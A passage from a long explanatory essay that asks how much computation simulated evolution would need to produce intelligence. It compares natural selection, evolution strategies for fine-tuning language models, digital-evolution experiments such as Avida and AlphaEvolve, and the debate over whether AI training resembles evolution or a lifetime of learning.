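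Johnston and colleagues simulated square tiles that assemble themselves into larger shapes, as a model of how proteins join together. The tiles could form about 13 million different 16-tile shapes, all equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical shapes, roughly a millionth of the total, made up about 30% of the outcomes. Real protein complexes show a similar preference for symmetry.

This bias can make a search much faster. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reports that simulated populations find common forms orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones. In *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018) found that mutations favouring simple patterns sped up simulated evolution compared with uniformly random ones. These mutations could also produce modularity, meaning structure made of separate parts, and preserve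 useful structures once they appeared. Such a process should easily find designs like a brain that reuses the same circuit many times.

But a population can also end up with a form that mutations produce often, even when a rarer form would be fitter. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, showed this with a model of how RNA molecules fold. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found the same in biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer to demonstrate the power of selection. They checked all 46 million combinations of genes within a fixed range and found that some figures were many orders of magnitude more likely to appear than others. In their simulations, a moderately fit figure that mutations produced often could take over the population instead of a fitter, rarer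 one.

Researchers have not settled how much such biases steered evolution in nature, and *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* calls it a hot topic of research. The question may matter less to engineers, because Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks with random parameters also strongly favour simple outputs. Anyone who evolves neural networks may therefore get a similar bias without first evolving a genome, though it might not favour the same reusable parts.

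### How much to subtract

A saving of about five orders of magnitude seems plausible. Ignoring a hundred irrelevant traits might save one order of magnitude, and a population ten thousand times smaller would save the other four while still leaving 10^17 worms, enough for many niches.

Assuming a reduction of ten orders of magnitude would be risky. On the same reckoning, it would require shrinking the population to 10^12 worms, or tests that identify promising brains with far less computation than simulating a natural lifetime takes. The mazes and pictures are tiny problems compared with evolving a mind, so they can't rule out such tests. But to use them, the engineer would have to know what to reward in creatures still hundreds of millions of years of evolution away from intelligence.

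## How much does one trial teach natural selection, an evolutionary algorithm and gradient descent?

Even an engineer who knew what to reward would need a huge number of trials if each one revealed very little. When an owl eats a mouse, selection acts against all of the mouse's genes together, including the good ones. The death doesn't show which gene made the mouse slow, or whether the mouse was just unlucky.

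### One bit per generation

We can calculate a limit on how fast selection can improve a genome. Suppose an animal reproduces asexually and has a genome of a million sites, each of which starts out randomly right or wrong. Each animal has two offspring, and half of all offspring die before they can breed.

If the deaths were random, a descendant would have k particular sites right with a chance of 2^−k. Selection can raise the share of animals that have them right, but removing half of the population can at most double that share. So after T generations,

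share with all k sites right ≤ 2^T × 2^−k

and it takes about k generations before most animals can have all k sites right. Selection therefore adds at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, per generation. Getting the whole genome right takes about a million generations.

Harsher selection adds little information. Keeping one animal in a thousand gives at most 10 bits, because 2^10 is about 1,000. Keeping only the best of the evolution anchor's 10^21 worms would give about 70 bits, and keeping only the best of 10^17 would give about 56. This is another reason to think a simulation could use far fewer worms, as long as it kept enough variety.

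Sex can greatly raise the limit because it lets selection act on many sites at once. Suppose an animal's score is its number of right sites, the lower-scoring half die, and the survivors mix their genes freely. When half of the million sites are right, scores have a standard deviation of √1,000,000 / 2 = 500. The survivors average 0.8 standard deviations above the population mean, so the average score rises by 400 in one generation. Mixing the survivors' genes then creates new variation for the next round. The gain shrinks as the wrong sites run out, but getting the whole genome right takes only about 2,000 generations, an average of 500 bits per generation. A genome of G sites takes roughly 2√G generations.

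This is a best case because it assumes that every site matters equally, that the effects add up, that the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance, and that deaths depend entirely on genes. If genes explain only 1% of the variation in survival, progress is ten times slower. Sex can break up good combinations if a gene is useful only alongside another particular gene. Selection also has to keep removing new harmful mutations, which leaves less of it to spread good variants.

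These limits make evolution look extremely inefficient as a computation. Asexual animals reproducing once a year could have gained at most 600 million bits, about 75 megabytes, in 600 million years. Dividing the anchor's 10^41 FLOP by that gives roughly 10^32 FLOP per bit. Even at 500 bits per generation, each bit would take hundreds of times the computation used to train Grok 4. The figures are this high partly because the anchor counts every species with neurons, and most of them contributed nothing to human genes.

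### A direction for every parameter

Evolution and machine learning both feed credit for performance back to the components of a circuit, as *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) describes. They differ in how precisely they assign that credit.

Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every parameter in two passes. In the forward pass, the network produces an output and the program measures its error. In the backward pass, the program works through the same calculations in reverse order to find how much a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so computing a gradient takes about three times as many as computing a score, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion.

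A search that gets only scores has to guess. It can change all d parameters at random and see whether the error falls. To see how good such a guess is, treat the change as an arrow of length 1 in d dimensions, with components v₁ to v_d, and choose the axes so that the true gradient points along the first one. The alignment of the guess with the gradient is then v₁. Because the arrow has length 1,

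v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d² = 1

and because a random arrow favours no axis, each term has the same average, which must be 1/d. The squared alignment is therefore 1/d on average.

With a billion parameters, the squared alignment is one in a billion, so the alignment is about 0.00003 and the guess is within two thousandths of a degree of perpendicular to the gradient. If the program tests the guess to find which way along it is better, a small step that way reduces the error by 0.00003 times as much as an equally long step along the gradient.

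Averaging many guesses, each weighted by its score, improves alignment with the gradient slowly. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the average of N guesses into a useful part of constant length and a useless part √((d − 1)/N) times as long, so the squared alignment is about N/(N + d). When d is a billion, thirty guesses raise it to three in a hundred million, and reaching one half takes a billion guesses. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) similarly prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the squared error of such an estimate grows in proportion to (d + 1)/N. Whitelam and colleagues' proof that random mutations follow the gradient on average still holds, but for a large network the averaging would take hundreds of millions of times as much computation as calculating the gradient.

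Gradient descent's advantage is smaller than comparing one bit with a billion numbers suggests. A gradient calculated from one sentence shows how to fit that sentence better, but it can't contain more information about the world than the sentence does. Training still takes a great many sentences, but the backward pass avoids the extra work of finding out which parameters to change.

### Thirty copies of a language model

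On this reckoning, improving a large language model by random changes should be hopeless, yet since 2025 several groups have done it. They use evolution strategies (ES), a type of evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a single parent. The program makes N copies of the parent, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy, and scores them. It then discards the copies and changes the parent's parameters by

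(α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here ε₁ is the noise in the first copy, Z₁ is how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. Copies that score below average also help, because the parent moves away from their noise.

Salimans and colleagues brought ES to deep learning in 2017, using it to train networks that played games and controlled simulated bodies. ES networks in those years had at most a few million parameters, and the populations were large. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest 2017 population at 1,440, while *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 10,000.

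Qiu and colleagues used only 30 copies, on pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that score a model's answers and use gradients to make the better ones more likely. Each method could try the same number of puzzles. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. It usually needed less than a fifth as many attempts as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy.

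*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a smaller advantage when comparing ES with GRPO on a newer 4-billion-parameter model, again using 30 copies.

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion, Countdown | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion, Countdown | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
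| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, Countdown | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion, Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion, mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion, chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

Sarkar and colleagues made ES much faster by giving each copy a simple pattern of noise that a graphics chip can apply quickly. Their method, EGGROLL, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. EGGROLL tests every pattern of noise twice, once added and once subtracted, and compares the two scores. Kaya and Hashemi instead tested each pattern once and compared its score with the average of the other copies, which roughly halved the error for the same number of tests. In equal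 training time, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 79% on school mathematics problems with their method and 71% with EGGROLL.

This doesn't mean that random guesses beat an exact gradient, because the gradient in reinforcement learning is also very noisy. The score arrives only at the end of a long answer, and the program has to estimate how much each of hundreds of words contributed to it. When the training data give the correct next word, the program can calculate the error for every word, and the gradient is far more informative. These models had also all learned language by gradient descent before ES began.

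### Why thirty copies can be enough

The 1/d calculation treats every parameter as equally important. If performance on a task depends on only 3,000 combinations of a model's billion parameters, random changes to the rest don't affect performance, so only the alignment within those 3,000 dimensions matters. With 30 copies, the squared alignment there is about 30/3,000, or 1%, instead of three in a hundred million.

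There is some evidence that pretraining leaves a model in this condition. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a small pretrained language model could learn to classify film reviews by adjusting about 1,800 to 2,600 random combinations of 413,314 parameters. The number of combinations was around half a percent of the number of parameters, compared with 14% to 32% for two small networks trained from scratch. The paper warns against extending the result to large language models, since it covers one tiny model and one task. Qiu and colleagues also mention low dimensionality only as a possible explanation.

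Hoy and colleagues provide better evidence for the harmless directions. If most of the movement is random, the distance D that ES moves a model with d parameters in T steps should follow

D² = α²dT/N

They used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task. For 4 billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of 87 after one task and 173 after four, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO reached similar accuracy by moving the network only 1.0 and 1.8. In Dailey and colleagues' simple model, the useful part of an ES step has length α, so a hundred steps contribute at most 0.075 of useful movement. The network learned the task even though nearly all of the distance it moved under ES was noise.

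But the noise isn't always harmless. After both models had trained on four tasks in a row, the ES model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly. On an instruction-following test, the ES model improved and the GRPO model got worse.

Another possible explanation is that good models are easy to find. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that models expert at various tasks are densely packed around pretrained weights, in which case a few random copies would often include an improvement. This may help early in training. But when Dailey and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on puzzles, all 30 copies scored worse than the parent for most of the training, yet the parent kept improving.

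This is possible because random noise in billions of dimensions has almost exactly the same total size in every copy. The noise therefore damages all the copies about equally, and the differences between their scores still show which directions are better. Averaging the copies keeps the useful part and cancels much of the noise, and the parent then takes a step small enough to avoid the damage. A step of the same size toward only the best of the 30 copies also improved the model, but significantly less.

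An asexual population couldn't improve this way, because if all the offspring are worse than their parents, selection has nothing better to keep. A sexual population comes closer to ES. In the million-site example, a gene spreads if animals that carry it do better on average than animals that don't, so every animal's fate affects the result, as every copy's score does in ES.

Even two copies can be enough to improve a model. With so few, both often solve a puzzle or both fail, and the tie provides no information. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, showed that the usual rescaling of scores also causes problems. Without it, two copies improved models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and on classifying questions, though Cho and Han don't claim that two are always enough.

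Training from scratch is much closer to what evolution had to do, and small populations do badly at it. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random parameters with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population predicted text slightly better than a comparable network trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits of error per byte, against 3.58), but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two did much worse. The success of 30 copies therefore shows how much pretraining had already accomplished, and gives little reason to expect that replaying evolution would require only modest compute.

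### When there is no slope to follow

Gradient descent needs a slope to start, and many goals don't have one. Suppose a finch can open a seed only if its beak is at least 11 mm deep, and the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At 10 mm the slope is zero, since a slightly deeper beak also fails. But in a population whose beaks average 10 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, 16% of the birds succeed. If the average rises to 10.5 mm, 31% do. The population's success rate therefore has a slope that selection can follow, even though a single bird's score has none at 10 mm.

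This works only if some candidates succeed. If the average beak were 4 mm, about one bird in a trillion would open the seed, and selection would have almost no differences in success to act on.

Sarkar and colleagues also used ES to train a language model whose parameters are all 8-bit integers, which can't change by the tiny amounts that gradient descent normally requires. They suggest using ES for systems that combine neural networks with ordinary programs, such as a calculator or a memory, where gradients can't pass between the two.

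Selection can also choose between designs when no small change leads from one to the other, as with a network of six layers and a network of seven. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a design somebody has already chosen, using a learning rule somebody has already written. Natural selection produced the brain's wiring and its learning rules without anyone choosing a design or writing a rule.

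However, comparing learning rules takes a huge amount of computation, because each trial includes a full run of learning. Testing a thousand rules in human-sized brains for thirty years each would take 10^27 FLOP, twice the computation used to train Grok 4, and selecting the best one would provide at most 10 bits of information. It would help to use tests that need less computation and to propose better changes than random ones, as language models now do for computer programs.

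### A search space nobody can describe

The inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms has led people to opposite conclusions about the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would reduce the anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3% for this reason, which would move the forecast earlier. Lin thinks the anchor is too low because it leaves out the compute needed to search as wide a range of brain designs as evolution did.

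She proposes describing a space that contains all the brain designs evolution tried, then calculating how much computation various methods would need to find a human brain, or some other general intelligence, in it. Trying every design in turn would give an upper limit. But even a tiny part of that space contains far too many designs to try. The 302 neurons of *C. elegans* form 90,902 ordered pairs, and if each pair is either connected or not, there are 2^90,902 possible wiring diagrams, or about 10^27,000. The size of the space is therefore a poor guide to how hard the search is. The difficulty depends much more on how often a small change to a working brain produces a better one, which nobody can calculate without being able to describe the designs.

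Wiring is only part of the problem. Lin writes that evolution's search space seems much larger than that of 2020 algorithms "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Brains mix forward and backward signals, their state changes by more complicated rules than an artificial network's, and their structure can change during an animal's life. Ahuja and Schmidt found the objection too difficult to quantify.

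Hobbhahn's argument is strong once an engineer has a design that gradient descent can train. Lin's argument matters if existing designs can't reach human-level intelligence and engineers have to search for a new kind. Cotra assumed that the designs of 2020 would be good enough with enough computation. If she was right, engineers won't need to search the space that Lin describes.

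## What has evolution inside computers produced so far?

How well evolution has worked on computers so far matters if existing designs fall short and engineers have to search for a new kind of mind. Researchers have been evolving programs since about 1990 and have produced parasitic programs, logic circuits and programs that copy themselves, but nothing close to an animal's range of abilities.

### From Tierra to Avida

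In Tierra, programs compete for processing time and memory on a virtual computer. The ecologist Tom Ray wrote the first program himself, made sure it could copy itself, and set no goal for its descendants. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that its mutated descendants diversified and evolved symbiosis and parasitism. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls the results "limited but interesting".

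In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami calls Tierra a proof of concept. He wanted a system as well suited to controlled experiments as bacteria are, so he built Avida with the help of undergraduates. They left it running overnight and sometimes found in the morning that a bug had led evolution down a strange path.

Each organism in Avida is a loop of instructions that copies itself with occasional errors. Running the instructions takes energy, and an organism gets more energy if it performs logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The only logic instruction is NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, so organisms have to build every other function from it. Performing a function that needs at least n NANDs multiplies the energy supply by 2^n. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions is EQU, which outputs 1 wherever its two inputs agree.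 It needs five NANDs and multiplies the supply by 32.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started 50 populations with 3,600 copies each of the same handwritten ancestor. It had 50 instructions and could copy itself, but it couldn't perform any of the nine functions. After about 16,000 generations, 23 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues also ran populations in which some functions earned nothing:

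| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 50 populations rewarded only for EQU tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned energy. Yet none of the more than one billion genotypes tested in the EQU-only populations could perform EQU. Simpler functions were evidently needed as stepping stones, but no particular one was essential, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of them.

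Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population's ancestry mutation by mutation. The ability to perform EQU appeared at the 111th step. The step before it had destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two organisms had that genotype. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. A search that kept only the best candidates would probably have discarded this ancestor, just as goal-directed selection discarded the robots that set off along the correct route in the maze.

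The researchers supplied a series of rewards leading to EQU, which a sceptic could object to. They reply that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer about biology, but an engineer would have to supply a similar series of rewards leading to reasoning. Avida's rewards were easy to design because every rewarded function uses the same NAND instruction. EQU could still evolve with several of the intermediate rewards missing, which is encouraging.

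These experiments were also tiny. A population of 3,600 organisms ran about 30 instructions each per time step for 100,000 steps, which is roughly 10^10 instructions. A single nematode's neurons do that much computation in 12 days, using Cotra's figures and counting an instruction as one operation. Avida shows that a small simulated search can accumulate complexity in the way Darwin described, but with so little computation, it is hardly surprising that it didn't evolve anything like a mind.

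### Why does new complexity stop appearing?

Digital populations tend to reach a certain level of complexity and then mostly produce variations on what they already have. The usual explanations are that the computer was too slow, the simulated world was too simple, or the encoding (the language in which the programs or genomes are written) made useful changes too rare.

The simplicity of Avida's world is clearly part of what limits evolution there. The population that Lenski and colleagues traced could perform all nine rewarded functions by step 306. Together these multiply an organism's energy supply by 2^25, or about 34 million. After that, an organism can gain only by copying itself more efficiently, and a faster computer would not change this. But more time might well have helped the 27 populations that never evolved EQU.

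One way to enrich a simulated world is to let organisms make it harder for each other. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an Avida experiment in which a parasite could infect a host, and steal some of its processing time, by performing a logic function that the host also performed to take in resources. Coevolving with parasites led the hosts to evolve complex traits and made them more evolvable. An engineer who removes parasites to save computation could therefore remove something useful, at least if the parasites attack through the abilities she wants to evolve.

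POET, a system that researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses along with the simulated two-legged robots that have to cross them. It adjusts the robots with evolution strategies, keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and regularly tries robots from one course on another. Some robots learned to cross courses that robots trained on those courses from scratch could not. But the first version could vary only a few features, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, and it eventually ran out of new challenges. A later version generated the landscapes with small neural networks and kept producing new challenges for longer. This again suggests that the simulated world limited what could evolve, although POET's robots only had to walk.

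These explanations are hard to separate completely, because a richer world usually takes more computation to simulate. The encoding is easier to study on its own, since researchers can keep the rules of a simulation and change the programming language.

### Programs that copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did this without writing the first organism by hand. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one longer program, and then split it back into two. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other while they ran, and the computer did not score them.

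Most of their experiments used BFF, a language in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. Programs that copied themselves took over the soup in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs. With a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, such programs took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs.

No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language that has only one instruction but can in principle express any program. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant of the language that allows a 25-byte replicator, but that soup also stayed almost completely random after billions of executions. The chance of a particular 25-byte string appearing at random is about 10^−60. Many other strings would presumably work too, but a partial replicator doesn't copy itself, so selection can't preserve it. The SUBLEQ programs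 were stuck for much the same reason as the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that BFF's replicators arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. They got about as many takeovers with no random mutation at all, and when they ran the soup for only 128 epochs, replicators took over in 3 of 1,000 runs. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, tested this conclusion with a program that detects the first replicator, rather than waiting for one to take over. They compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

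| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| The BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so adding or subtracting 64 can line up the start of one program with the start of the next. Random generation with this hint needed 53 times fewer programs than the soup. The paper's figure of 25 appears to count each pair of programs once. With the same hint, a method that mutated one byte in 200 at a time also beat the soup, needing 1.9 million programs. Without any hint, that method needed 950 million.

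So the interactions in the soup were necessary for a replicator to spread, but they were not an especially good way to find one. Knierim and colleagues still think recombination is powerful in biology, but no longer consider BFF an effective model of it. Their results also show how much a little human knowledge can help a search, since knowing which bytes were worth trying made the mutation search 500 times faster.

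In 2020, Google researchers published AutoML-Zero, a search designed to use as little such knowledge as possible. It evolved complete machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. Each candidate had to learn a small image-classification task before the search scored it. The search found simple linear models, then small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and later several refinements that researchers already knew. An outer loop of evolution had therefore produced an inner loop of learning. But the researchers had chosen the operations, and useful programs were so rare that the search could test enough candidates only because each task took a fraction of a second.

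### Letting a language model write the mutations

Since a small hint can speed up a search 500 times, somebody who understands the code should be able to speed it up far more. Recent systems use a large language model for this. The best known is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

A person first writes an evaluator that scores solutions automatically, supplies a working program and marks the parts that may change. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the person also gives expert instructions for the particular task. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

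1. It picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, and some other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator scores the changed program, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the new program and its score in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one.

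The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, which needs 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. Some methods use fewer than 48, but they don't extend to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for 14 matrix sizes, in one case reducing the number of multiplications from 93 to 90. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, though some gains were tiny. On a problem of Paul Erdős, for example, it lowered an upper limit from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

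FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used a smaller language model and needed millions of samples from it, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. That number understates the amount of searching, because AlphaEvolve often evolves a search program instead of the answer itself. Each program may then run for 1,000 seconds, testing constructions without the language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, designs a search that an ordinary computer can carry out with little compute. For the matrices, AlphaEvolve started from a standard algorithm that used gradient descent, and the improved versions still used gradient descent.

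Other groups now use the same method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, to study how many ones a matrix can contain without forming a forbidden pattern.

### A coding agent that edits itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and directs its work. The agent rewrote this code, while the model stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The DGM tests its changes instead.

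In each of 80 rounds, the DGM chose an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The agent studied the records of its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The DGM then tested the new version on 10 programming tasks. Versions that could still edit code stayed in the archive as possible parents, even if they scored poorly, and the DGM tested them on 50 more tasks. It tested the most promising agents on another 140.

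| Test and language model | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified use the agent that evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the improvements carry over to other models. On Polyglot, the gain was 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used to choose the agent, but 16.5 on the full test. About a third of the apparent improvement came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

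In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. The DGM's scores are therefore weak evidence of how good its agents were at programming in general. The comparison between the first and last agents is more trustworthy, because both used the same model and scores on Polyglot also improved.

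Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so agents never got better at improving agents, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the DGM kept only the latest working agent, and a single bad change made later progress harder. The full version beat both. Two ancestors of its best agent did worse than their own parents, much as a harmful mutation preceded EQU. This is good evidence that keeping and selecting variants adds something to what the language model can do by itself.

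Later systems also change the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the family tree is, rather than by one agent's score, because a mediocre ancestor may have excellent descendants. In the DGM, the rules for choosing parents are fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the newer Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

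### How much of this is evolution?

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds. The tasks were 6 mathematical problems and 10 from programming contests, and five language models wrote the changes.

Much of the search was wasteful. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common change was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to help. On the contest problems, two of the four systems often found programs that did better on the public tests but worse on the hidden ones.

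Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard method and 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the entire run. In one case, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while evolution had reached only 0.521. So at least on these problems, simple tuning could have replaced much of the later evolution. Pelleriti and colleagues also cite a study by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

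The best program in a run was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program. In Avida, lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, a function the researchers could write in 19 instructions. If selection had picked the best of all 100 programs at each of six changes, it would have supplied at most 6 × log₂(100), or about 40 bits, by the reckoning used for natural selection. That is enough to specify five characters of code. The language model gets more feedback than this, because the prompts also contain scores and error messages, but nearly everything in the finished program must still come from the starting code and what the model already knew.

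AlphaEvolve's language model learned from programs and mathematics written by people. When it suggests a better optimiser for a neural network, it draws on decades of research in which people tried many optimisers and published the good ones. A mutation in Avida, by contrast, replaces one instruction with another at random. AlphaEvolve's success is therefore strong evidence that selection can improve on informed guesses, at least where a computer can check the answer, but very weak evidence that blind search would make progress with a similar number of trials.

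### What would count as evidence?

No experiment so far comes close to testing whether simulated evolution can produce general intelligence. Even a run with as much compute as Grok 4's training would fall so far short of the evolution anchor that its failure to produce an intelligent creature would be very weak evidence that simulated evolution can't produce one.

Measuring how results change with more computation would be more informative. Suppose researchers started with random networks, used no human text or code, and did not reward reasoning directly. If each tenfold increase in computation led to new abilities that built on earlier ones, that would support premise (3″), especially if the creatures evolved ways of learning that also worked on problems absent from their world. Solving a task that the researchers had broken into small rewarded steps would be much weaker evidence.

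If populations instead stopped at the same level after a thousandfold increase in computing power, in several rich worlds and with several encodings, it would probably not be the main thing missing. Rerunning evolution would then require a new idea as well as faster computers.

A first test of this kind is feasible if the world takes little computation to simulate. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 10^14 times as much computation as one of the Avida populations, and one five-hundredth as much as training Grok 4.

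## Is training an AI more like evolution or like one lifetime of learning?

A run of 10^24 FLOP is tiny as a rerun of evolution, but it is about as much computation as one human brain performs in 32 years. Whether training an AI corresponds to evolution or to a single lifetime therefore changes the computation one might expect it to need by 17 orders of magnitude. People match the two sides in three main ways:

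| View | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training is like evolution | Training | What the model works out during a conversation |
| Training is like a lifetime | Engineers writing the training code | Training |
| Training is a mixture | Nothing exactly | Nothing exactly |

Training an AI resembles evolution in some ways and a lifetime of learning in others. It starts with a random network and produces one that can learn new things from a prompt, much as evolution turned nerve nets into brains that learn. But training also corrects a single network after each mistake, which is closer to how a child learns than to breeding a population.

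### Who writes the learning algorithm?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that training an AI is more like one lifetime of learning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a person. Byrnes rejects the idea that AGI development will combine three features: engineers run an automated search, the search does most of the design work, and the resulting AGI no longer needs the search. Evolution fits this description, since it designed the brain from scratch and people can think without further evolution. Byrnes considers it plausible that engineers will build AGI through a process with two of these features, but not all three.

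He prefers to compare the genome to the code engineers write. Learning during life then corresponds to running that code, and an adult corresponds to the trained model. The engineers take the place of natural selection, so nobody has to run a search like evolution's.

Byrnes mainly argues that automated search suits programs that are complicated but quick to test. An image classifier, for example, has to reflect the shapes and colours of thousands of objects, which nobody could write down by hand, but a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can rest on a simple principle, as gradient descent does, but a full test of one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Byrnes adds that a learner invented entirely by a search would probably run many orders of magnitude more slowly, because programmers would not understand it well enough to make it efficient,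 and their software tools could not do so either.

Readers who replied to the post thought he underrated automated search. One pointed out that machine learning, unlike aircraft or robot engineering, already relies on enormous automated searches, which have produced vastly better models with little change to the underlying algorithms. Another mentioned AutoML-Zero and Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer, 2026) describes Clune's plan as automating the design of networks and their learning algorithms, and the creation of tasks for them to learn from.

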